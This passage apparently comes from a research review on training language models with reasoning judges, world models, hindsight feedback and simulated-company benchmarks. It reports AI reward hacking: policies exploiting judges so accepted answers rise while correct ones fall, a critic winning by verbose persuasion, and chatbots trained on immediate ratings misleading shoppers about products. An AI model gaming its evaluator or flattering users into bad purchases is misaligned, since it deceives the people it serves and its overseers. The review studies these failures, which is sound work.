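Mathematics gives a better test of whether reasoning judges are more useful, because the final measure doesn't depend on a model's judgment. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on 3,000 hard problems without showing the judge any correct answers, then tested the policy on five mathematics competitions.

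| Judge used in training | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2% |
| Best of three judges that give only a number (7–8B) | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning and trained to judge this policy's answers | 43.4% |

Reasoning helped here, and a small judge that reasoned beat judges more than four times its size that gave only a number. The judges also differed in model family and training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Reasoning did almost nothing for the Llama judge. A judge has to know enough mathematics for its reasoning to find the errors.

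A judge's accuracy on a fixed test was again a poor predictor of how well a policy trained with it would perform. One of the number-only judges led a public ranking of such models, but the policy trained with it averaged only 36.0 per cent. When Whitehouse and colleagues gave the trained 32-billion-parameter judge a correct answer to compare with, its accuracy rose from 81 to 92 per cent, but the policy trained that way scored 43.2 per cent, no better than without the answers.

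Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied judges that answer yes or no without reasoning, using problems with known answers. As a small policy trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 per cent. More accurate judges were fooled less, but none of them clearly improved a policy's accuracy on new problems. A larger policy improved by about 5 points when the reward came from the correct answers instead of a judge. These results support Liu and colleagues' finding that policies exploit non-reasoning judges, and they do not depend on treating another model's judgements as the truth. Wang did not test reasoning judges under the same conditions.

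### What reasoning can and cannot supply

A judge that works through a mathematical solution can find a flaw because the flaw is in the solution itself, while one that answers immediately may respond to the confident tone instead. The same applies to much written work. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a fixed test of judges on legal answers, found that reasoning usually made them more accurate. The paper suggests that reasoning helps judges notice unsupported claims and avoid being swayed by fluent writing.

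A critic can also do part of the judge's reasoning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided. The policy's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without, compared with 77.3 per cent when the reward was based on the correct answers. The larger benefit was that accuracy held up as training continued, whereas it declined without the critic. The critic needed a word limit because in early trials it persuaded the judge nearly every time by writing at length.

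A judge can find a contradiction in the furniture maker's break-even figures in the same way, but predicting whether rivals will cut their prices is a different problem. Suppose that rivals have spare factory capacity in half of the markets a newcomer enters. They cut prices in 90 per cent of those markets and in 30 per cent of the others, which makes 60 per cent overall. A judge that knows only the overall rate can do no better than predict a price cut every time, and it will be right 60 per cent of the time. A judge that also knows which markets have spare capacity can be right 80 per cent of the time by predicting a cut only in those markets.

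If the memo mentions idle factories, reasoning may help the judge see why they matter, since a rival with idle machines can make extra furniture cheaply. More reasoning can't supply that fact if it is missing from both the memo and the judge's own knowledge. Reasoning can also produce a sensible argument for the opposite conclusion, since these rivals might be short of money and unable to afford a price war. Only a record of what happened in earlier markets can show which argument is usually right.

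Experiments on predicting results fit this account. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a given test. A model trained only on the outcomes was right 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for a version that learned to reason first and 61.1 per cent for GPT-5, which did not have this training. Mule and colleagues observe that researchers often find the explanation for a result only after seeing it. Gong and colleagues also found that more reasoning did not make GPT-5.5 any better at predicting journal tiers.

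Both studies suggest that the outcomes contributed more than the reasoning did, but they don't show that reasoning is useless for predicting outcomes. Mule and colleagues' reasoning model first imitated explanations that other models had written or found in papers, and poor explanations may have held it back.

The distinction doesn't explain the reversal that Raychev and colleagues found, since reasoning did help their judges on the fixed test. A judge that has all the evidence it needs can still be easy to exploit.

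When a judge lacks information, providing it may help more than having the judge think for longer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports that good example answers made weaker judges more accurate on open-ended requests and improved the models trained with them, though the final tests again used model judges. In Self-Trained Verification, a correct solution helped a model find flaws it had missed.

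Giving the evaluator the correct answer in a few cases may be enough to keep training on course. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, rewarded a model according to how likely an evaluator was to call its mathematics answers correct. Accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. Using four evaluators together did not prevent the collapse, but showing the evaluator the correct answer in 1 per cent of cases largely prevented it. If the same were true of strategy memos, a company would need to know the outcomes of only a small share of them, but nobody has tested this on work where the outcome also depends on luck.

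## Predicting consequences before they happen

Outcomes, including the small events that follow each action, can train a model's forecasts even when nobody can judge its decisions. If the furniture maker's model predicts that a foreign landlord will refuse a shorter lease, the landlord's reply shows whether the prediction was right, even if nobody knows whether a shorter lease is a good idea.

A world model is a model's ability to predict what will follow from an action. Learning to predict needs no grader, because the right answer is whatever happened next. It also provides more feedback than a final score. An agent that takes 40 steps may get only one reward, but it sees 40 results it could have predicted. Failed attempts provide this feedback too, which helps when every attempt in a group scores zero and ordinary training has no differences in score to learn from.

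A good world model could also simulate the consequences of decisions nobody has carried out, so the developer would not have to wait for real events.

### Rating advice after seeing its result

People usually rate a chatbot's advice when the conversation ends, before they have acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that such a rating is partly a forecast, which the chatbot itself can influence. If it exaggerates a product's good points and leaves out the bad ones, the customer expects a good purchase and gives a high rating. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, collects the rating later:

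1. A real or simulated user consults the chatbot and makes a decision.
2. A world model simulates what follows from the decision.
3. The evaluator sees this result and then rates the advice.

In simplified form, the two kinds of rating estimate different things:

immediate rating ≈ E[benefit | what the user believes after the conversation]

hindsight rating ≈ E[benefit | what the world model predicts]

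The chatbot's words shape the user's beliefs, but the developer can keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt. Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot then has no incentive to distort the world model's predictions, even if they contain mistakes.

They also prove that a long enough look ahead gives nearly the right comparison between two chatbots. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, the error in the comparison is at most

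γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total benefit can't exceed 10. The error is then at most about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. This bound covers only the consequences that the evaluator doesn't see, not mistakes in the simulated ones.

The main test was a simulated online shop with three products, such as three televisions. The chatbot could see a table of their prices and features, while the customer had to ask. Each customer needed one feature, such as 8K resolution. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, learned whether the product had the required feature and then said which shop had served it better. Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on 10,000 such preferences and compared them with models trained on preferences that the customer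 gave before learning the result.

A purchase without the required feature scored −1, and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so buying a television for $1,860 when another suitable one cost $1,438 scored 0.77. The table gives averages for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1.

| When the customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | True benefit |
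|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulation by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a simulation by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, yet their satisfaction was close to the maximum. One chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its table did not list that television's resolution. For advice on restaurants and online courses, satisfaction also rose as the true benefit fell.

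Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with help from Llama-3-8B chatbots trained in the two ways. Each person rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether the purchase met the requirement and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
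|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference is large, and the first row shows why immediate ratings could not have revealed it. But the study used only ten scenarios, and participants saw replies the chatbots had written in advance and shopped for a feature the researchers had assigned. The outcome was also easy to simulate, because it depended on a fact in the product table. The study is good evidence that people give better feedback once they know what happened, but much weaker evidence that a model could simulate the first year of a shop abroad. Liang and colleagues say that complex, multi-stage situations will need more elaborate simulations.

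In one of their failures, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended one for $950 without mentioning a suitable one for $770. Customers learned only about the product they had bought, so they couldn't tell that the chatbot had left out a cheaper one. A version of the method that shows the customer every product's features avoids this problem, but a real company's records never include such complete information about the options it rejected.

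Later work has mostly confirmed the problem and has done less to test the remedy. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) further tested the Llama models that Liang and colleagues had trained on immediate feedback, and found that this training systematically made them more indifferent to the truth. It used the same models, so it is not an independent replication. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) applied simulation to advice with wider consequences. It described the decision behind Volkswagen's emissions scandal to a model without naming the company or the year. The model's first answer missed the risks, but its answer after a simulation warned of legal and reputational damage. This is a single, well-known case, and even without the names, the model may have drawn on training data about the scandal.

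### Learning from the results of an agent's own actions

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the real results of an agent's actions instead of simulated ones, and they use no rewards. They start with expert demonstrations, such as a person booking a flight on a website. At each step of a demonstration, the agent also tries several actions of its own and records what happens. If it enters an invalid date, for example, it sees an error message.

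In one version of the method, the agent learns to predict these results and then to copy the expert. In the other, it compares the result of the expert's action with the results of its own actions and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. An agent looking for a shirt under $20 might note that the $30 red one has the right colour but exceeds the budget. The agent then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action.

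Both versions beat plain copying in all eight environments and with all three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B in five of the environments.

| Environment | Copying experts only | Predicting results, then copying | Explaining results and copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld (school science in text) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
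| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The explanations helped only when the agent had seen the results. When Zhang and colleagues had the model explain the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, success fell to 25.0 per cent on WebShop and 74.2 per cent on ALFWorld, lower than when it simply copied the expert. Agents that had seen the results also needed fewer demonstrations. On WebShop, one trained with an eighth of the demonstrations did better than one that copied all of them. When the researchers added ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, the agents that had learned from their own actions still did better.

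The method needs no rewards, but it relies on the expert's judgement. The explanations assume that the expert's action was the best one, and they became less useful when the agent tried many alternatives, some of which also led to success. The agent must also be able to try several actions from the same starting point. A company that opens a shop in Spain can't do this, because it can't undo the decision and try another from the same position.

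### From predicting a result to valuing it

Two methods from 2026 add prediction to reinforcement learning itself. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, train the policy to predict what the environment will return after each action, using attempts that it makes anyway:

total loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × prediction loss

λ = 1 − (group's average reward / highest possible reward)

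Prediction therefore gets full weight when every attempt in a group fails and no weight when every attempt succeeds. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method raised the success rate of group-based training (GRPO) from 70.0 to 77.9 per cent on ALFWorld and from 60.6 to 68.6 per cent on WebShop. On questions that required searching for information, a 3-billion-parameter model gained less than one point. The method added about 2 per cent to the training time.

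Adding prediction helped most where rewards were rarest. With ordinary training, Llama-3.2-3B reached only 4.0 per cent on WebShop, because it rarely earned a reward to learn from. Adding prediction raised this to 62.2 per cent. The model could then learn how the shop responded to its actions before it had completed many purchases, and once it began to succeed, it could learn from the rewards too.

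When Lu and colleagues also matched actions with the wrong results, most of the gain disappeared, so the agents had evidently learned something about what their actions cause. But training them to predict everything with a standard prediction loss, which heavily penalises the model for missing unpredictable details such as product names, made the agents perform worse than no prediction training at all.

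A correct prediction also doesn't show whether a result is good. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, give the example of a task that requires a hot mug. Heating the mug may produce only a brief confirmation, while opening a cabinet may reveal a long list of useless objects. Their method adds an estimate of value:

1. The policy proposes four actions and carries out the first.
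2. A separate world model predicts what the agent would see after each one.
3. A second network, the critic, estimates the chance of eventually completing the task from each predicted situation.
4. Training makes the action with the best estimate more likely and the others less likely.

If only one of the four proposals is the preferred action, it gets an extra advantage of +0.75 and the other three get −0.25 each. These values are multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, which depends on how reliable such comparisons have been. To measure reliability, the agent returns to an earlier step in some attempts, takes a different action and continues to the end. Late in training on ScienceWorld, when the critic clearly preferred one action, that action led to the better outcome in 84 per cent of the pairs whose outcomes differed. When the critic's estimates were close, it did little better than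 chance.

One ScienceWorld task asks the agent to select a non-living thing and move it into a box. Selecting air seems to work, but air can't be moved into a box. The critics gave this choice a 3 to 34 per cent chance of success, compared with 54 to 80 per cent for walking into the hallway. When the researchers played both choices to the end 24 times, selecting air never succeeded and going to the hallway succeeded 19 times. The critics had identified the mistake many steps before the final reward would have revealed it.

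Gao and colleagues compared their method with Lu and colleagues' method and with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that already trains a critic.

| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO with about 40 per cent more real steps | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| PPO, also predicting results | 85.4% | 35.6% |
| PPO, predicting results and valuing them | 87.5% | 52.9% |

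Prediction alone was enough on ALFWorld, where most tasks follow a similar routine. On ScienceWorld, which more often requires the agent to prepare something first, only the version that assigned values to the predictions clearly helped. The figures in the third row come from single runs, so the small drop on ScienceWorld may be due to chance. The full method used roughly three times as much computing time as PPO with a similar number of real steps.

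All these methods predicted only one action ahead. Gao and colleagues allowed 40 steps per task, but the critic had to account for everything after the next step. In an early test on ALFWorld, their world model exactly predicted 99.7 per cent of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26 per cent of those that revealed new objects. Much of what the furniture maker wants to know, such as how much spare capacity its rivals have, does not follow from what it has already seen.

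### How errors grow over a longer forecast

A strategy needs predictions that reach much further ahead. Suppose a world model predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, the errors are independent and the model never recovers from one. The chance that a 20-step forecast is correct throughout is then

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
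| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If errors were independent, the model would need to be about 99.5 per cent accurate at each step to get all 20 steps right 90 per cent of the time. In reality, one error makes others more likely. If the model wrongly predicts that rivals will hold their prices, it will probably also get the company's sales, cash and next decision wrong.

A long forecast is much more reliable if it can recover from errors. If it has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, and a 50 per cent chance of getting back on track once it has, the chance of being on track levels off at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent. New evidence can put a forecast back on track. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends regularly returning to observed facts, along with shorter simulations and estimates of uncertainty. The furniture maker could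 replace its predicted prices with the real ones each month, but only once its plan is under way.

How fast errors build up depends on the environment and the model. *From Word to World* (2025) tested whether sequences of actions produced inside a text world model still worked in the real environment. Consistency was between 91 and 96 per cent in three structured environments, including ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but typically below 80 per cent on WebShop, where the model simulated varied search results poorly. In *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), a test of models that generate video, the worst model's consistency fell from about 90 to 30 per cent over nine actions, while another model's hardly declined.

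A model can also avoid feeding each prediction into the next. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a false fact in a simulation. Step-by-step prediction kept carrying the false fact forward, but the fact's effect faded when a model reasoned towards the distant result without reusing its intermediate predictions. The second method was also more accurate over long horizons. Still, *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that most tests report success at one fixed horizon, so it is hard to know how far ahead any of these models can be trusted.

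### Plans that work only in the simulator

Even if a model is accurate on average, a policy trained to seek high predicted rewards can learn to make bad choices from its errors. Suppose opening two shops would earn the furniture maker €1 million, but opening twenty would lose €4 million because rivals would respond to such a large threat. A simulator that leaves out this response might predict a profit of €1 million for two shops and €8 million for twenty. Training on these predictions would teach the policy to recommend opening twenty shops, even though the prediction for two is correct.

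*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a general definition of this problem. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a strategy π. The world model is exploitable if there are two strategies, π and π′, for which

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

The paper proves that in a large enough set of strategies, such a pair always exists unless the model ranks all the strategies in their true order or rates them all the same. The proof doesn't show that training will find the pair, or that the loss will be large. The paper also derives a horizon within which the model is safe to use if small reversals are acceptable.

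A chatbot that can't influence the simulator's mistakes can still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. This weakens Liang and colleagues' argument that those mistakes give the chatbot no incentive to distort anything. In their shop experiment, switching to a weaker simulator lowered the true benefit only from 0.18 to 0.12, but a simulator of rivals' behaviour could be wrong in many more ways.

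As a policy changes, it also moves away from the situations its world model learned from. When Gao and colleagues stopped updating the world model during training on ScienceWorld, its predictions became less accurate as the policy changed. The final success rate was 38.7 per cent, compared with 47.2 per cent for a matching version that kept learning from real actions. The furniture maker could update its simulator in the same way, but only as fast as real results arrive.

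### Which predicted result is better

Even a perfect simulator would not be enough to choose a plan, because choosing also requires a standard for judging the predicted outcomes. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) observes that feedback from an environment records what an action led to but not what the agent should have done instead. Each method therefore takes its standard from another source. Liang and colleagues gave every customer a definite requirement, while Zhang and colleagues relied on experts. Gao and colleagues trained their critic on the final scores of more than 6,000 attempts on ALFWorld and 12,000 on ScienceWorld, all of which either completed the task or failed.

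The furniture maker has no comparable set of scored attempts. A good world model might predict that rapid expansion would probably double sales but carry a 20 per cent risk of the company running out of cash. Directors who disagree about how to weigh growth against safety could all accept that forecast and still give the memo opposite scores.

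## Strategy and management decisions

Even if the furniture maker's directors agreed to judge every plan by its profit, the company would still learn slowly from its own results. It makes hundreds of decisions a year but gets only one profit figure, and luck affects that figure more than most of the decisions do.

### How many firms one lesson takes

Suppose the yearly profits of similar furniture makers have a standard deviation of €500,000, and opening shops abroad raises expected profit by €100,000, or 0.2 standard deviations. An analyst wants to detect this by comparing firms that opened shops with firms that didn't. By the usual standards, the comparison should have an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect of this size and only a 5 per cent chance of reporting one when there is none. The number of firms it needs is

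firms per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The normal distribution gives 1.96 for the 5 per cent standard and 0.84 for the 80 per cent one.

| Effect on yearly profit, in standard deviations | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 1.0 | 16 |

One firm's history can't replace such a comparison. The furniture maker would need 784 years of data to match the study of 392 firms per group. If it spent five years without foreign shops and five with them, and nothing else changed, it would have about a 6 per cent chance of detecting the €100,000 effect, hardly better than the 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Nearly a fifth of the differences it detected would point the wrong way.

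Training doesn't need statistical significance, however, because it adds up many weak signals. If two firms differ only in this choice, the one that chose better earns more in a given year about 56 per cent of the time. An evaluator that simply favoured the more profitable firm would have a J (the share of good work accepted minus the share of bad work accepted) of about 0.11. As long as luck was equally likely to help either choice, this evaluator would improve a policy roughly a ninth as fast as a perfect one. Outcomes affected by luck can therefore still serve as training labels, but training needs many more of them. The furniture maker lacks such comparisons, since it has only one expansion and no otherwise identical firm that didn't expand.

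### One result and many decisions

A year's profit also reflects pricing, hiring, leases and dozens of other choices. If an analyst tests 50 choices that make no difference, two or three will look significant by chance. Keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5 per cent requires a stricter standard for each choice, which raises the number of firms needed from 392 to about 854 per group. Testing 50 choices therefore takes only about twice as many firms as testing one, provided that firms make each choice independently of the others. If every firm that opens foreign shops also borrows to pay for them, an analyst cannot separate the effect of the shops from the effect of the debt, however many firms are in the sample.

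The effect of one choice can also depend on the others. A low opening price may be profitable only in a large shop with heavy advertising. Fifty yes-or-no choices allow more than a thousand trillion combinations, and no record of past firms covers more than a tiny fraction of them.

Working out which decisions deserve the credit for a result is known as the credit assignment problem. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a learner can solve it if it sees only the total reward at the end of each attempt. They found a method whose need for attempts grows roughly as

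C × d × H³ / ε²

H is the number of steps in an attempt, and ε is how far from the best strategy the learner may end up. d measures how complicated the learner's possible explanations of the rewards are, and C measures how hard it is to gather data on all the situations that different strategies lead to. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the data needed for the guarantee by eight, which is a large increase but still far less than trying every combination would need.

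The method works in rounds:

1. The learner considers explanations that fit the totals it has seen and favours the one that promises the highest reward.
2. For each step h, it follows the strategy that this explanation recommends up to step h, then switches to a fixed default until the end.
3. It adds the new totals to its data and repeats the process.

The switching in the second step helps separate each step's contribution from the next. A company can't restart a foreign expansion for every h.

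A more obvious approach is to estimate from past totals which decisions worked, then plan with those estimates. Chen and colleagues show that this can fail completely, because a wrong estimate can keep the learner away from the choices that would correct it. The learner then never finds a good strategy, however long it tries. For example, a company that wrongly concluded from its records that small shops never make a profit would stop opening them, and so would not find out that it was wrong.

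They also prove that a learner can need exponentially more attempts if it sees only the total reward instead of each step's reward, even when an attempt has just two steps and the learner already knows how its actions change the situation. In their example, the number of attempts needed grows roughly with d² when the learner sees each step's reward, but exponentially with d when it sees only the total.

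A simpler, invented case shows how much a total can conceal. Suppose a company makes 20 yes-or-no choices when it sets up a shop. First-year profit is €10,000 for each right choice. Second-year profit is €200,000 minus the first year's profit, so the two-year total is always €200,000, unless all 20 choices are right, in which case the total is €400,000. A company that sees the first-year figure can change one choice at a time and find the right combination within 21 attempts. A company that sees only the total learns from each failure only that the combination was wrong, and would need about 524,000 attempts on average.

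Real profits rarely cancel so neatly, and the proof shows only that some problems are this hard. Still, it gives a company a reason to record intermediate results, provided they are part of the outcome the company cares about or reliably predict it, as a good surrogate index does.

### How people learn from delayed results

Managers face the same shortage of clear outcomes, yet many trust their intuition about strategy. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for trusting intuition. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgement and Klein had studied the skilled intuition of fire commanders, but they agreed on both conditions. The environment must contain stable links between what an expert can notice and what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Firefighting and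 nursing often meet both conditions, but long-range political forecasting and picking individual shares do not. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people can feel just as sure where neither condition holds.

Kahneman and Klein also repeat a story about a doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting typhoid. The doctor examined one patient's tongue after another with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made every prediction come true. A director who expects a foreign shop to fail, and so gives it little money for advertising, may learn the same kind of false lesson.

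Strategic decisions are weakly linked to their outcomes, managers get little practice at making them, and feedback comes late. The closest experiments are Sterman's studies of how people manage systems with delays. In the experiment described in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), teams of four ran a supply chain for beer, with each player acting as retailer, wholesaler, distributor or brewer. Orders and deliveries took weeks to arrive. Customer demand rose once, from four cases a week to eight, and then stayed constant. The teams' orders swung wildly, and their average costs were about ten times those of a simple ordering rule. When stocks ran low, players ordered more without allowing for the beer already on its way. Afterwards many of them blamed fluctuating customer demand, though it had changed only once.

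These players failed despite receiving accurate figures every simulated week. They misread the cause, so they learned the wrong lesson. If they had graded each other's decisions, their grades would have reflected the same mistake.

Practice can improve people's results without teaching them to handle delays. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, Paich and Sterman (1993) had people manage a new product in a simulated market several times. Their average results improved, but they did not come to understand why sales boomed and collapsed, and stronger delays and feedback effects hurt them as much in later attempts as in earlier ones.

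Delayed results are hard to learn from partly because managers don't know how long to wait for them. In *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (2009), Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman simulated learners that divided resources among activities with delayed payoffs. Learners that assumed the wrong delay often settled on a poor division, even when they were otherwise quite sophisticated. If staff training takes a year to raise the furniture maker's sales and its managers expect a result in three months, they will see only the cost and stop the training.

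This evidence weakens the case for having experienced managers grade strategy, since their experience may have taught them little about which strategies work. It applies less to models, which can study the records of thousands of firms rather than the handful of cases a manager experiences.

### Language models in charge of simulated companies

A simulator removes the shortage of outcomes, because researchers can run the same company many times. Several tests put language models in charge of a simulated company. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has models choose contracts and assign staff at a start-up. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes them finance chiefs in a simulator called EnterpriseArena. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives them a subscription-software company, while *CEO ARENA* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has eight firms compete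 in one market. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has models run a football club.

| Test | Simulated time | What makes feedback late or unclear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseArena, March | 132 months | New funds arrive one to six months after the request | 16% of runs survived to the end |
| YC-Bench, April | 1 year | Dishonest clients reveal themselves only through failed contracts | 5 of 12 models made a profit on average |
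| CEO-Bench, June | 500 days | Mistakes appear later as cancellations and a worse reputation | 3 models ended above their starting cash in their best run; none matched a rule-based program |
| FM-Bench, August | 20 years | Youth players and facilities pay off years later | All 15 models kept their club to the end |
| CEO Arena, September | 500 days | Product projects typically take 45 to 150 days | 3 of 8 models made a profit on average; 2 did so reliably |

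The tests differ too much for the rows to show a trend. The best model in YC-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6, turned $200,000 into $1.27 million on average, but Anthropic has since released several newer versions. The low survival rate in EnterpriseArena is also for models from early 2026. Size did not explain which models survived there, since a 9-billion-parameter model clearly outperformed one with 397 billion.

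Some failures occurred even though the models had received clear feedback, because they did not turn it into a rule for the next decision. About a third of the work on offer in YC-Bench comes from clients who secretly increase the workload after the agent accepts, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. The rewards look attractive, so the agent has to notice that work for certain clients keeps failing. It must also write this down, because it sees only its last 20 turns and a notebook. Half of the models accepted such work more often than they would have by choosing at random, and in about two thirds of the runs the agent never listed a client to avoid. These clients accounted for 47 per cent of bankruptcies.

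Even immediate feedback can be hard to learn from when it changes what the agent is trying to learn. In FM-Bench, other clubs have hidden asking prices for players, and each rejected bid raises the price. No model worked out the prices from hundreds of rejections, and the median was 30 offers per completed signing. Still, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.94, against 95.54 for a program that could read all the hidden information, so this weakness had little effect on its overall score. Of six first-time human players, four lost their clubs and the best finished at the bottom of the models' ranking.

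In EnterpriseArena, the agent can close the books, ask for funds or do nothing each month. Closing the books gives it accurate accounts but uses up the month, so it can't also ask for funds. A company that waits to ask until its cash is nearly gone may fail before the money arrives. A real finance team can close the books and seek funds at the same time, though it also has limited time to find out how the company is doing.

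The results also show how much outcomes in a simulator still depend on luck. None of the strongest models in CEO-Bench made a profit in all three runs. Claude Opus 4.8 built up a larger customer base than Claude Fable 5 and then lost every customer midway through the simulation, so its growth in the first few months was a misleading sign that its strategy was worth copying.

In CEO Arena, Yan and colleagues ran a market with a given agent, then reran it with the same economic shocks and a fixed rule in the agent's place, a comparison no real company can make. On average, GPT-6 Astra earned $116,000 more than the rule and GPT-5.6 Sol earned $132,000 more. Yan and colleagues had picked the rule by searching through results from 75 simulated worlds, so it had in effect learned across many runs, and the best models beat it within one.

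Such comparisons need fewer runs when the shocks are shared. If the two results then correlated at 0.9, detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 39 pairs of runs instead of 392 independent firms per group. But the other seven agents also react to the replacement, and their reactions vary. Yan and colleagues examined the effect of each agent on each rival, and only four of the 56 effects were larger on average than their spread across five runs.

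### Doing well in one run and improving across runs

A high score in a single run doesn't show that a model has learned from its mistakes or would do better next time, because the score may come from what the model already knew about business. Measuring learning requires repeated attempts at the same unfamiliar task.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced such a test in July. The research group had models play the opening of Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card game about exploring a wilderness, up to 30 times in a row. The models' weights stayed the same, so a model could improve only through its notes and summaries of earlier games. Only the last fifth of the games counted, so models could use the others for practice. Scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives an expert had achieved.

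As in the YC-Bench bankruptcies, delay can't explain this. In Earthborne Rangers, "fatigue" removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The player sees each loss at once. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue, and a random player loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and did not improve with practice. They also explored little, using one type of deck in at least half of their practice games. A written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

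By October the picture had changed. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better measure of learning:

learning score = best of the last two games out of ten − best of two games without practice

The models play the two games without practice in a separate run, knowing from the start that both count. In July, learning scores were zero or negative. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. The human figure may slightly overstate learning, because Epoch compared people's last games with their first ones, which they knew would not count.

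Models can therefore now learn from a handful of their own attempts at an unfamiliar task, working out what went wrong without anyone pointing out their errors. This is important evidence against the view that models can't learn from mistakes their evaluator doesn't see. But the game has an exact score, and every attempt starts from the same position, whereas a company's second expansion takes place in a different market, with different staff and rivals who remember the first.

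An exact score can also fail to measure the intended skill. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, which lists that researcher's reports, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch called the approach legitimate, and a company that found a similar shortcut to profit would probably keep using it. But Epoch banned the card because it let players avoid most of the planning that the test is meant to measure.

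### Forecasting real ventures

Simulated markets follow rules that somebody wrote, so success in them may not carry over to real ones. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026, working draft) tested models on 30 American technology projects whose results nobody yet knew. The projects were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had launched after the models' training data ended. Each model compared every project with every other, in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The researchers turned these into a ranking and later compared it with the amounts the projects raised.

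| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Human evaluators | 0.04 to 0.45 |
| Several leading models | above 0.60 |
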